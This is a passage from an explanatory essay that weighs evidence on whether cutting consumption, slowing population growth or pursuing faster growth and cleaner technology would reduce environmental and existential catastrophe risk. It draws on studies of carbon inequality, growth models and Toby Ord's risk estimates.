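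The newest worldwide figures come from *Global inequalities in ownership-based carbon footprints* (2025), in which Chancel and Rehm cover 197 countries and territories from 2010 to 2022. They found that the richest 1% own assets responsible for 41% of the emissions from privately owned firms. That is more than their 36% share of the world's wealth, mainly because rich people hold much of their wealth in businesses, while people in the middle hold more of theirs in housing.

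| How researchers assign emissions | Top 1% | Top 10% | Poorest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 15% | 47% | 10% |
| Mixed, 2019 | 17% | 48% | 12% |
| Ownership of private firms, 2022 | 41% | 77% | 3% |

The mixed figures are from Chancel (2021), *Climate Change & the Global Inequality of Carbon Emissions (1990-2020)*. The last row leaves out emissions from state-owned assets and from households' own cars and boilers, and covers 58% of the world total. The richest 1% therefore own the sources of about 24% of all emissions (0.41 × 0.58). The World Inequality Lab's *Climate, a Capital Problem*, a chapter of its 2026 report, mistakenly gives the 41% as a share of all emissions. When Chancel and Rehm also shared out the omitted emissions, the richest 10% accounted for 60% of the total (53% to 66%, depending on the assumptions).

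The ownership method gives some odd results because it counts shares but not bonds or bank deposits. A million dollars or euros in shares is assigned roughly 75 to 150 tonnes of emissions a year, while a million in the same companies' bonds is assigned none. Data on what rich people own are also poor outside Europe, the United States and China, so Chancel and Rehm filled the gaps with average portfolios from developed countries.

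Emissions figures based on consumption are more useful than those based on ownership for deciding whether the affluent should consume less. If a shareholder sells a stake in a cement works, its emissions are counted as the buyer's and the works keeps running, whereas if the same person stops flying, demand for flights falls. The ownership figures are better evidence for taxing or regulating polluting assets, as Chancel and Rehm propose.

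The consumption shares also give a rough idea of how much this lever could achieve. The top 10% emit 4.7 times the world average per person, and the next 40% emit about 1.1 times the average. If the top 10% came down to the level of the next 40%, and nothing else changed, world emissions would fall by about 36%. If the top 1% alone came down to the level of the rest of the top 10%, emissions would fall by about 11%, so limits on the super-affluent alone would leave most emissions in place. Even the larger cut would happen only once. If emissions then grew at 1.2% a year, as carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels did in the 2010s, they would return to their original level in about 38 years.

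Wealth is also an imperfect guide to where emissions are easiest to cut. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *This is how fair climate action works* (2026) covers household spending in 88 countries. Emissions per unit of spending differed more between households with similar incomes than between rich and poor households. The differences depended on whether households owned a car, where they lived and what energy they used.

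### Population growth in Congo and consumption growth in the United States

The strongest reply that this camp makes to population policy concerns timing and place. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose population the United Nations expects to double by 2054, had about 109 million people in 2024, so it would add another 109 million. Chancel puts average emissions in sub-Saharan Africa at 1.6 tonnes per person a year and in North America at about 20 tonnes. At the African average, which is probably too high for Congo, the extra people would add

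$$109 \text{ million} \times 1.6 \text{ t} \approx 0.17 \text{ billion tonnes a year}$$

The United States has about 345 million people, who emit 20 tonnes each, or 6.9 billion tonnes in total. Thirty years of population growth in Congo would therefore add the same amount of emissions as a 2.5% rise in the American footprint. If American consumption per person grows by 2% a year with no improvement in technology, the American footprint will rise by that much in about 15 months.

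The comparison needs two corrections, and both weaken the argument. First, Congolese people will probably not stay so poor. If the extra 109 million emitted 6.5 tonnes each, about today's world average, they would add 0.7 billion tonnes, equal to about five years of the same American growth. Second, American technology has improved. Emissions produced inside the United States fell by 17% per person between 2010 and 2022, even though Americans consumed more. If the American footprint falls in the same way, growth in American consumption will not increase it, and the argument must depend on the footprint's current size, which is about ten times the 0.7 billion tonnes.

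The case for cutting consumption by the affluent also looks stronger when damage is measured by carbon dioxide than by ecological footprint. In Dasgupta and colleagues' comparison of countries, ecological footprints followed population much more closely than income. Someone who worries mainly about cleared forests in the Congo basin therefore has more reason to care about population there than someone who worries mainly about the climate.

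Cutting consumption reduces emissions sooner than lowering birth rates does. A family that gives up a car cuts its emissions this year, while one fewer birth this year mostly reduces emissions decades later, when the person would have been an adult. Some critics also call the focus on African births racist, because it shifts blame from people who emit a great deal to people who emit very little.

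Cutting consumption by the rich could also make room for the poor to consume more. *Impacts of poverty alleviation on national and global carbon emissions* (2022), by Benedikt Bruckner, Klaus Hubacek and three colleagues, estimated that lifting more than a billion people out of poverty, as the UN development goals require, would raise world emissions by at most 1.6% to 2.1%, though emissions in some of the poorer countries of sub-Saharan Africa could more than double. "Consuming less is the only option," Hubacek said in the University of Groningen's *Fighting poverty won't jeopardize climate goals* (2022). Bruckner and colleagues estimated that ending only extreme poverty would raise emissions by less than 1%, according to Resilience's *Eradicating extreme poverty would raise global emissions by less than 1%* (2022). *Ending extreme poverty has a negligible impact on global greenhouse gas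 emissions* gives a higher estimate, 4.9% of 2019 emissions, but this is still far below the share of the richest 1%.

However, rich countries are no longer quite the right target, because 63% of the inequality in emissions between individuals now comes from gaps within countries (Chancel 2022, *Global carbon inequality over 1990–2019*). China and India also have many heavy emitters.

### How much a decent life needs

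Researchers have tried to estimate how much consumption would be enough for the affluent by listing the goods and services that a decent life requires, then adding up the energy and materials needed to supply them. The French economist Timothée Parrique, who favours degrowth, gave the philosophical basis for this approach in *A response to the World Inequality Lab* (2026), where he held that needs are "universal, finite and satiable", even if people in different cultures meet them in different ways. Wants, especially wants for status, have no such limit.

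The best-known calculation of the energy needed for a decent life is *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), by Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues. In it, each person has about 15 square metres of living space at a comfortable temperature, enough food, 50 litres of clean water a day and 4 kilograms of new clothes a year. Each household of four has a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop, and everyone over ten has a phone. Everyone has access to schools and hospitals, and travels between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres a year, depending on where they live.

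Supplying all this takes about 15 gigajoules of energy per person a year, or a little over 4,000 kilowatt-hours. The average American uses more than ten times as much. The world would need about 149 billion gigajoules in 2050, which is less than 40% of its recent use and about as much as it used in the 1960s, when it had a third as many people as it would in 2050.

Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, used a similar list that included housing, health care, schooling, refrigerators, computers and public transport. They concluded that decent living for 8.5 billion people would take 30% of the energy and resources the world uses now. For materials, that is less than 4 tonnes per person a year, against about 13 tonnes today. They would use part of the remaining 70% for science, public amenities and further consumption. They argue that poverty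 persists because economies produce the wrong things, and that ending it does not require every country to become as rich as Germany.

To reach these totals, Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assumed that the most efficient buildings, appliances and vehicles would spread to every country by 2050, which would be a huge technical and industrial effort. They also assumed that everyone would live near the minimum. *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* (Millward-Hopkins, 2022) later found that if some people consume much more than they need, the total must be higher for the poorest to have enough.

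A more recent study, *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed*, estimates that the world uses about 2.5 times the energy and materials needed for everyone to live decently. If inequality within countries stays as it is, more would be needed, and current use is only about 1.5 times that amount. With the same inequality and technology, a population a quarter larger, as the United Nations projects for the 2080s, would reduce this ratio from 1.5 to 1.2. Without a large reduction in inequality, population growth would therefore use up more than half of the surplus on which Hickel and Sullivan rely.

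Few people would choose to stop at the minimum, either. The average German has about three times as much living space as the list allows. The study that estimated that ending extreme poverty would add 4.9% to emissions also found that higher income targets would raise them notably, and concluded that the hard problem is providing "sustainable middle-income standards of living". *Quantifying the energy and emissions implications of consumption redistribution in the UK* notes that no country has so far met all its citizens' basic needs while staying within its share of the planet's limits. Defenders of the estimates reply that the list is a floor, and that it is more generous than critics suppose. The estimates are good evidence that a decent life for everyone is physically possible at much lower energy use, but much weaker evidence about what people would accept.

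### What cutting consumption would require

The case depends on technology being too slow to prevent catastrophe by itself. If clean energy and better farming can remove the danger in time, people would give up consumption for little gain in safety. The case also depends on emissions elsewhere not offsetting the cuts. When one country burns less petrol, the world price falls a little and drivers elsewhere buy more. People who spend less may invest the money, and those investments cause emissions too.

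Public support is harder to assume. *Underestimation of personal carbon footprint inequality in four diverse countries* reports a survey of 4,003 people in Denmark, India, Nigeria and the United States, in which people at all income levels underestimated how unequal carbon footprints are. These perceptions were linked to support for climate policy, so better information might help, though the survey cannot show that it would. People also find it easier to support limits on the rich than on themselves, and many voters in rich countries are in the global top 10%.

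The remaining assumption is that innovation would continue as consumption fell. Rich countries spend about 2.7% of GDP on research and development. If their GDP fell by half, they would have to spend 5.4% to keep research funding at its present level. South Korea and Israel already spend about that share, so it is possible, but their economies were growing when they reached it. A shrinking country would have to protect research while it had less money for pensions, wages and public services. Hickel and Sullivan argue that governments could direct the surplus to science. Wiedmann and colleagues left open whether a country could cut consumption and stay economically and socially stable, and noted that nobody had yet tried it on a large scale.

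## The case for continued growth and cleaner technology

Supporters of continued growth think cleaner technology offers the best protection against environmental disaster, and that prosperous, growing societies are the ones that develop it. Hickel and Sullivan trust governments to keep paying for research while rich economies shrink, but supporters of growth doubt that this would work.

Supporters of continued growth and cleaner technology disagree about how much population and income matter. Jesse Ausubel, an environmental scientist at Rockefeller University in New York, and Hannah Ritchie, a data researcher at Oxford, think environmental harm depends almost entirely on technology, so changing population or income would do little to reduce it. Several economists think both matter a great deal, because people invent the technology and wealth pays for it. If the economists are right, policies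 that reduce population or income could slow the technological progress Ausubel and Ritchie are counting on.

### Technology as the main lever

Ausubel wrote in *The Liberation of the Environment* (1996) that science and technology "increasingly decouple our goods and services from demands on planetary resources". He later dated the turning point in the United States to about 1970, according to extracts in Conversable Economist's *Peak Farmland, Peak Timber, Peak Car Travel, Peak Child* (2015). From then on, Americans used less land, timber, water and minerals per unit of output, and more recently less in total. Ausubel thought this happened because buyers and producers changed their habits, not because resources ran out.

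Farmland is Ausubel's clearest example. The land farmers need equals the number of people, times the crops each person uses, divided by the yield per hectare. If population grows by 1% a year, use per person by 0.5% and yields by 2%, farmland shrinks by about 0.5% a year even though people eat better on average. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2015), Ausubel said the world had reached "peak farmland". He estimated that wasting less food, spreading the best farming methods and giving up biofuels would free an area the size of India. He also pointed to France, where forests and population have both doubled since 1830.

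France is a weaker example than it looks. Over the same period coal replaced firewood, and French farmers now feed livestock partly on soybeans from South America, so some of the land that supports French consumption is abroad. World cropland has also kept expanding since Ausubel's talk, although pasture has shrunk.

In Sustainability by Numbers' *Population growth or decline will have little impact on climate change*, Ritchie argues that emissions per person must become very low within a few decades for the world to reach net zero between 2050 and 2070, and that populations change much more slowly than that. Once emissions per person are low, extra people add little. Two billion more people would add 13 billion tonnes a year at today's 6.5 tonnes each, but 1 billion at half a tonne each.

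Relying on cleaner technology while growth continues works well for carbon dioxide because emissions per unit of energy can fall close to zero. It works less well for land, since every person needs some food and yields cannot rise forever. The case also rests more on forecasts than on past results, since carbon dioxide emissions were still rising in the 2010s.

### Why more people could mean more technology

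Ausubel and Ritchie say little about where the technology comes from. The economist Julian Simon argued that it comes from people, and that more people have more ideas. Modern growth theory expresses this argument mathematically, and Jones (2022) used it in *The End of Economic Growth* to examine what happens when the population shrinks.

The theory starts from a peculiarity of ideas. If a factory uses a tonne of copper, nobody else can use that tonne. If an engineer designs a better solar cell, every factory in the world can use the design at once, and it never wears out. Economists call such goods non-rival. Jones therefore writes output $Y$ as

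$$Y = A^{\sigma} N$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $A$ is the stock of ideas and $\sigma$ measures how much ideas raise productivity. Dividing by $N$ gives income per person, $y = A^{\sigma}$. Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person, so a bigger population can be richer on average if it discovers more.

In the simplest version, each person adds the same small percentage to the stock of ideas:

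$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha N$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of ideas, and $\alpha$ is a constant. If population stays level, ideas and income per person grow at a steady rate forever. Now suppose population shrinks at a rate $\eta$, say 1% a year. Each year there are 1% fewer people having ideas, so income grows 1% more slowly than it did the year before. Growth never quite stops, but the total is limited, just as someone whose first stride is a metre long and whose every later stride is 1% shorter will never walk more than 100 metres. If $g$ is the starting growth rate of income, income per person approaches

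$$y^{*} = y_0\, e^{g/\eta}$$

If income per person initially grows 1% a year ($g$) and the population shrinks 1% a year ($\eta$), income levels off over centuries at 2.7 times today's level ($y^{*}$), while the population halves every 69 years. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

The simple version is probably too generous, because ideas seem to get harder to find as the stock grows. Jones allows for this by changing the second equation to

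$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha N^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

A larger $\beta$ means past discoveries make new ones harder to find. If $\lambda$ is below one, extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With estimates of these parameters from studies of research productivity, income per person levels off only 60% to 90% above today's. Growth of 2% a year would raise income per person by 60% in about 24 years.

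| | Population stays level | Population shrinks by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas stay as easy to find | Income grows at a steady rate forever | Income stops about 170% above today's |
| Ideas get harder to find | Income grows forever, but more and more slowly | Income stops about 60% to 90% above today's |

A fertility rate of 1.55 children per woman would eventually shrink the population by roughly 1% a year, so the steady decline in the right-hand column is plausible. Jones also built a version of the model in which parents choose how many children to have. If society waits too long in that version to encourage larger families, even the best possible policy can no longer prevent stagnation.

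In Jones's model, a stable population keeps getting richer whatever its size, while a population that shrinks forever does not. If world population settled at a lower level, as the Dasguptas want, income growth in the model would be slower during the decline but would not end. The model therefore counts against lower birth rates mainly if they never recover.

### Weighing ideas against scarce nature

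Jones left out natural resources. Eden and Kuruc (2024) included them in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* and asked whether a world that settles at a somewhat larger population would be richer or poorer per person. A larger population has more ideas, which raises income per person, but it must also share the same land, water and minerals, which lowers it.

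Eden and Kuruc model ideas with Jones's equation, but add that people slowly forget knowledge or stop using it. With a stable population, the stock of ideas settles where new ones just replace lost ones, and a 1% larger population supports a $\lambda/\beta$% larger stock. Estimates of this ratio range from 0.2 to 0.5, and Eden and Kuruc use about 0.3.

For nature, they use $\phi_E$, the share of the world's income that goes to owners of natural resources. It may seem an odd measure of scarcity, but it has a clear logic. If farmland were so scarce that people were close to starving, they would spend nearly everything on food, and most of the money would end up with landowners. In fact owners of farmland, forests, minerals and fossil fuels receive less than 5% of world income, and the share has no upward trend since 1970 although population has doubled. Eden and Kuruc use about 0.03. Putting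 the two effects together gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} - \phi_E \approx 0.3 - 0.03 = 0.27$$

so a world with 10% more people would be about 2.6% richer per person.

The Dasguptas' model, which allows for no new ideas or machines, gives the opposite answer, that a 10% larger population lowers incomes by about 5%. Over decades people can build more machines, so Eden and Kuruc's treatment is more realistic on this point.

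Their treatment of nature is more open to question. Nobody collects rent on the atmosphere or on a fishery open to everyone, so neither raises $\phi_E$ however badly people overuse it. Partha Dasgupta is worried about exactly these resources. Eden and Kuruc answer that overuse depends more on rules than on population size, and their model assumes that the world has reached a sustainable level of use. They therefore show that more people would probably raise incomes in a world that had already solved its environmental problems, but not that more people would help to solve them.

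Under that assumption, the resource share would have to rise about tenfold to reverse the result. Eden and Kuruc calculate that even if the world had to halve its use of nature to become sustainable, the share would rise that much only if machines, labour and know-how were much poorer substitutes for natural resources than the past fifty years suggest. They acknowledge an exception near an ecological tipping point, where 1% more people might reduce the available resources by 10%, which would reverse the result.

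### Asteroids, sea walls and voters

Some philosophers and economists worry about a smaller population because of its effect on the far future. Longtermists hold that improving that future should be a major moral priority, partly because so many people could live in it. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) warned longtermists that those people may never exist. If the whole world settled at the American fertility rate of 1.66, fewer than 30 billion people would be born in the future, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to below 20 million by 2345.

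Geruso and Spears describe three advantages of a large population. It produces more ideas, as in Jones's model. It also allows more specialisation. A world with a thousandth as many people would have far fewer molecular biologists, and might not be able to develop a new kind of vaccine during a pandemic. Finally, a large population can spread fixed costs, which don't rise with the number of people, over more people.

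Geruso and Spears illustrate fixed costs with an asteroid that costs the same to deflect whether it threatens ten billion people or ten million. If incomes per person are equal, a tax of 0.1% on ten billion people raises twice as much money as a tax of 50% on ten million. The example suits natural threats, whose likelihood doesn't depend on population. They set aside threats that become more likely as population grows, which include most environmental risks.

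In *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, Kuruc (2026) applied the argument about fixed costs to the climate. A sea wall costs the same whether the United States has 100 million people or a billion, and so does removing carbon dioxide that past generations emitted. Cooling the world by 0.1°C would require removing roughly 220 billion tonnes of it from the air. At $200 a tonne, this would cost $44 trillion, or $4,400 per person in a world of ten billion and $8,800 in a world of five billion.

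Kuruc's second argument is political. He holds that protecting nature depends on rules rather than on a small population. Tiny bands of early humans probably hunted many large mammals to extinction, while some modern countries with large populations have cleaned up their air and water. A shrinking population is also an ageing one, and older voters worry less about the environment and have less to gain from measures that bring benefits decades later. Kuruc admits that this is speculative and gives a counter-argument. If the sea can supply only so many fish a year, a smaller population can accept that limit more easily, because each person gets a bigger share.

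Kuruc thinks higher fertility would do little to worsen climate change. He and four colleagues estimated that immediately raising fertility to replacement level in every low-fertility country would add less than 0.1°C of warming by 2200, even on a pessimistic emissions path. They noted in *Is Less Really More* (2025) that the larger population could even reduce warming if it removed more carbon dioxide from the air.

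However, if population changes too slowly for lower birth rates to help the climate this century, it also changes too slowly for them to reduce the number of inventors or taxpayers by much in that time. In the scenario with replacement fertility, the world has only 17% more people by 2100. By Eden and Kuruc's figures, that would eventually raise income per person by about 4%, which is two years of ordinary growth. A child born today will not invent a better battery before the 2050s. The economists' case for more people, though strong for the twenty-third century, is therefore weak for the next fifty years, when most decisions about fossil fuels will be made.

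### Does research need people?

Population size is a poor measure of research effort. Most people never work in research, and whether a talented child does depends on schools, universities and laboratories. According to For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones himself asks how many gifted researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. He also attributes about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% yearly growth in American incomes since the 1950s to temporary causes, such as more schooling and a growing share of workers in research.

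Doubling the share of people who do research would make up for 69 years of population decline at 1% a year, which would weaken the link between births and technology for several generations. But Jones's figures also show that such gains run out, because neither years of schooling nor the share of workers in research can rise indefinitely.

Where the population grows also matters. Eden and Kuruc's figure of 0.3 is based on the assumption that population grows by the same percentage everywhere, including in the countries that do most of the world's research. Population programmes mostly aim to lower birth rates in poor parts of Africa, where few children get the chance to become scientists. If smaller families there meant better schooling for each child, lower fertility could increase the number of researchers.

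Artificial intelligence may weaken the link between population and the supply of ideas by doing the research itself. Geruso and Spears argued in 2023 that nobody could be confident that this would happen before the number of scientists falls. Their argument looks weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of research, but economists still disagree about how far this will go. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews some models in which automated research makes growth explode and others in which tasks that machines cannot do limit it. In the first kind, birth rates would hardly affect the supply of ideas.

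### Can faster growth make the world safer?

All these arguments treat growth mainly as a source of income. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell asked instead how growth affects the risk of an existential catastrophe. They assume that new technology makes the world more dangerous, yet find that faster growth usually makes humanity more likely to survive.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with the hazard rate $\delta$, the chance of catastrophe per year. The probability that humanity never suffers one is

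$$S_{\infty} = e^{-\int_0^{\infty} \delta_t\, dt}$$

The integral adds up the hazard rate over all future years. If the rate stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Freezing technology at a dangerous level therefore guarantees an eventual catastrophe. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough for the integral to stay finite.

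If danger depends only on the current level of technology, faster progress shortens each dangerous stage. Similarly, if rocks sometimes fall from a cliff onto a road and the danger depends only on where the car is, a faster driver is safer because they spend less time below the cliff.

The model then adds a choice about safety. Let $A$ be the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume. They actually consume a fraction $x$ of that and give up the rest for safety, for example through bans, carbon taxes or pandemic monitoring. The hazard rate is

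$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\, A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is a constant. Danger rises with technology at a rate set by $\alpha$, and restraint reduces it at a rate set by $\beta$. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. This means that a society could always become safer by keeping consumption level and spending all its further gains on safety.

A poor society gains a lot from consuming more, so at first it accepts the risks. As it gets richer, another car or holiday adds less to its welfare, while the future it could lose becomes more valuable. Eventually it starts giving up some consumption to reduce the risk, and the hazard rate falls after having risen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

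Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year and growth in technology at 2%. In the simulation, the hazard rate rises until about 2050 and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. If technology jumped ten years ahead today, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would skip ten years of risk at a little over 0.1% a year. This modest gain depends on today's hazard rate, which they assumed rather than measured.

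Under the same settings, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year in the long run, but people would let it grow by only 0.8%. After a century they would be giving up at least two thirds of what they could consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, growth protects people mainly because it makes them willing to accept severe limits. People who want to cap consumption and people who want growth therefore disagree less about whether to limit consumption than about how to reach those limits.

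### When faster growth raises the risk

Progress itself is sometimes dangerous, as when a laboratory tests a new pathogen. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the danger per year, the total risk stays the same, because the world runs the same experiments in half the time. If it more than doubles the danger, faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Once society has begun to restrain itself, faster progress also leads to more caution, so the danger would have to rise much more steeply with speed for acceleration to do harm. But in the simulation the world does not reach that stage until about 2050.

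In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high", because the risky technologies that already exist make stagnation unsafe too. Growth can still be too fast to be safe.

Faster growth can also increase the risk of catastrophe if safety doesn't keep up. In one example, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while the danger grows with technology. If progress is slow, the danger fades quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving, but faster progress makes catastrophe certain. The argument for faster growth also assumes that it speeds up everything evenly. That assumption doesn't hold for a country that expands coal mining faster than solar power.

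Aschenbrenner's earlier version was less optimistic in another way. It allowed for the possibility that a larger economy is more dangerous in itself. Aschenbrenner found that if this effect is strong and research yields less and less, "it may be impossible to avert an eventual existential catastrophe".

Critics mainly doubt that governments would behave like the planner in the model. Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, objected in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Fossil fuels raise a similar problem, because each country gets the cheap energy from burning them but shares the damage with everyone else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy is not optimal, but reply that slowing growth would reduce total risk only if policy failures were severe and lasting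 enough to outweigh the benefit of becoming richer and more cautious sooner.

The model fits climate change fairly well as long as growth advances clean energy faster than it raises energy demand, but it fits forests, fisheries and wetlands less well. Population Connection's *Population collapse*, a reply to Spears from an American group that campaigns for smaller populations, points out that the successes growth optimists cite, such as ozone recovery and reduced acid rain, had cheap and simple solutions. Industry replaced a harmful substance with a less harmful one, but a cleared rainforest can't be replaced that way.

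Kuruc replies that good rules can protect a forest at any population size. That is true, but many poor countries lack such rules now, and the model predicts that people start paying for safety only once they are rich. Forests may then grow back, as they did in France, but species that have died out in the meantime will not return.

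## Could environmental damage from growth cause a global catastrophe?

Slower population growth and lower consumption can reduce catastrophic risk only if the damage they prevent could become catastrophic. People who argue about this often make different claims. Some say environmental damage could itself kill a large part of humanity, some say it is an existential risk, and some make the more modest claim that it makes wars, famines and failed states more likely. Evidence for one of these claims may give little support to another. A drought that starved 50 million people would be among the worst disasters in history, but more than 99% of humanity would survive it.

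Researchers also disagree about how many deaths make a catastrophe global. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one proposal of 10 million deaths and the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold of 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed more than 10 million people, but no recorded famine has come close to killing 10% of the world's population.

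### Ord's estimates

The best-known estimates come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) gave a probability for each major existential risk over the next hundred years. He put climate change at about 1 in 1,000 and, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), rated other forms of extreme environmental damage as comparably threatening. Together, the two environmental estimates make up a little over 1% of his total for all risks, which was 1 in 6.

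Ord explained the climate figure in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He had hoped to rule out the worst mechanisms and mostly could. Carbon dioxide alone probably cannot boil away the oceans. He thinks a milder "moist greenhouse" effect, which might add 40°C, won't happen, but he could not rule it out with much confidence. Permafrost and frozen methane on the sea floor hold far more carbon than people have emitted, but scientists expect it to escape over many centuries, if at all.

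Burning every known reserve of fossil fuel might warm the planet by 9 to 13°C, which would be a global catastrophe by any definition. Coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet would stay habitable, and Ord found substantial habitable areas even in models with about 20°C of warming. He knew of no mechanism that would stop the survivors from keeping a civilisation going.

Most of the 1 in 1,000 is therefore an allowance for something scientists have missed. Ord's precedent is nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. People feared from 1945 that nuclear war might end humanity, but researchers did not identify this mechanism until the early 1980s. The argument is reasonable but supports only a rough number. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures were meant to "show the right order of magnitude".

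Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, later described two developments that had lowered the climate risk. The world's emissions were heading between the lowest two of the four paths scientists had used to represent the future. The IPCC had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Lower emissions matter more than the narrower range. If carbon dioxide doubled twice, the narrower range would reduce the top of the likely warming only from 9°C to 8°C, but with a single doubling the top would be 4°C. Ord did not give a new probability to reflect these changes. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, drew partly on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus and gave climate change about a third of the relative weight that Ord had.

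### Why population growth ranks low as a direct threat

Ord did not count population growth among the major dangers. According to Shortform, a site that summarises books, this is because the growth rate has been falling since the 1960s and the world has enough resources. For example, Ord calculated that there are about 26 million litres of accessible fresh water per person, and that desalinating more would cost about a dollar per thousand litres. He worried more about biodiversity loss, because people have a poor understanding of how far ecosystems can break down before they stop purifying water or renewing soil.

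The falling growth rate is a good reason not to fear a population explosion, but a weaker reason to ignore population altogether, because the total is still rising. In a review for a demography journal, *Toby Ord The Precipice*, McNicoll (2021) complained that Ord's vision "has no place for mundane demography". He also pointed out that Ord's estimates would be much higher if they didn't require the damage to be irreversible. A climate disaster that killed a billion people would not count toward the 1 in 1,000 if the survivors could recover.

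*Global population growth* (Kolk, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar judgement from the population side. The Global Challenges Foundation funded the project, which was carried out by researchers at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. They called population growth an existential risk only "in a weak sense", meaning that it could add to other dangers such as ecological collapse, and not in the strict sense of threatening early extinction. They also concluded that it would not, on its own, endanger civilisation or stop the world from feeding itself.

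They expected instead that if population grows faster than societies can adapt, future generations may face harder choices between material welfare and a healthy biosphere, and some of the harm to nature will be permanent. Most of the environmental damage this century will come from people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries, while the side effects of rapid growth will fall mainly on poor countries. That is a serious argument for acting, but it concerns quality of life more than survival. The phrase "in a weak sense" is also very broad, since almost any large trend can add to some other danger, so it matters how much the trend adds.

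### How large a risk factor could be

Ord suggested measuring a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor disappeared. He estimated that removing the risk of war between great powers would cut the total by about a tenth, lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by 1 in 60. He thought such a war was unlikely to be an existential catastrophe in itself, but countries that fear each other build more weapons and cooperate less on everything else.

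This method can show how the indirect effect of environmental damage might exceed the direct one. If shortages of food and water caused a tenth of the danger from great-power war, they would add 1 in 600 to existential risk, more than Ord's whole direct estimate for climate change. Nobody has measured that share, though. It could be a hundredth, in which case the indirect effect through war would be much smaller than the direct one.

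Ord called this way of thinking "dangerous" in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, because it lets people relabel nearly any worthwhile cause as a way to prevent extinction. Better schooling, for example, probably makes the world safer too. The objection applies with some force to population and consumption, because many steps separate a birth or a flight from a global disaster, and each step weakens the effect.

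### Extreme warming

The Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp and ten colleagues made the strongest case for taking climate catastrophe seriously in *Climate Endgame* (2022). Their main complaint was that scientists had written far more about 1.5°C and 2°C of warming than about 3°C or more, and ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes their description of the worst cases as "dangerously unexplored". Kemp and his colleagues expected mass death to come mainly through famine, extreme weather, war and infectious disease, and thought a warmer world would also recover less well from other disasters.

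They estimate that about 30 million people now live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast, and that about 2 billion could by 2070 if emissions are fairly high. That scenario also assumes rapid population growth, much of it in hot countries, so population growth raises the number both by adding to emissions and by putting more people in hot places. But the figure measures exposure, not deaths. People already live in such places, though in small numbers and often with air conditioning.

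Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that researchers had, if anything, relied too heavily on implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic outcomes remained plausible and neglected. The critics are probably right about emissions, since Ord's update supports their view. One model predicted a further 8°C of warming from the break-up of low clouds, but only at about 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly three times today's level. Kemp and colleagues have the better argument about the effects on societies. Climate scientists can estimate the probability of a 3°C rise, but nobody has a tested method for estimating how many states would fail or go to war at that temperature.

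### Seven boundaries out of nine

Warming is only one part of the damage. The planetary boundaries framework sets a limit for human pressure on each of nine processes that keep the Earth stable, including the climate, the ozone layer and the flow of fertiliser into rivers and seas. Its reference point is the last 11,700 years, when the climate was fairly steady and people developed farming and cities. *Planetary Health Check 2025*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, uses just one or two measurements to represent each process.

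In September 2026 PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) found that seven of the nine planetary boundaries had been breached. Four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to living nature, fertiliser flows, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals and plastics (Sangomla, *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, 2026). Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in a lower zone of increasing risk. All seven are at their worst level on record, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026). Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their limits, the ozone layer because of a worldwide ban on the chemicals that were destroying it.

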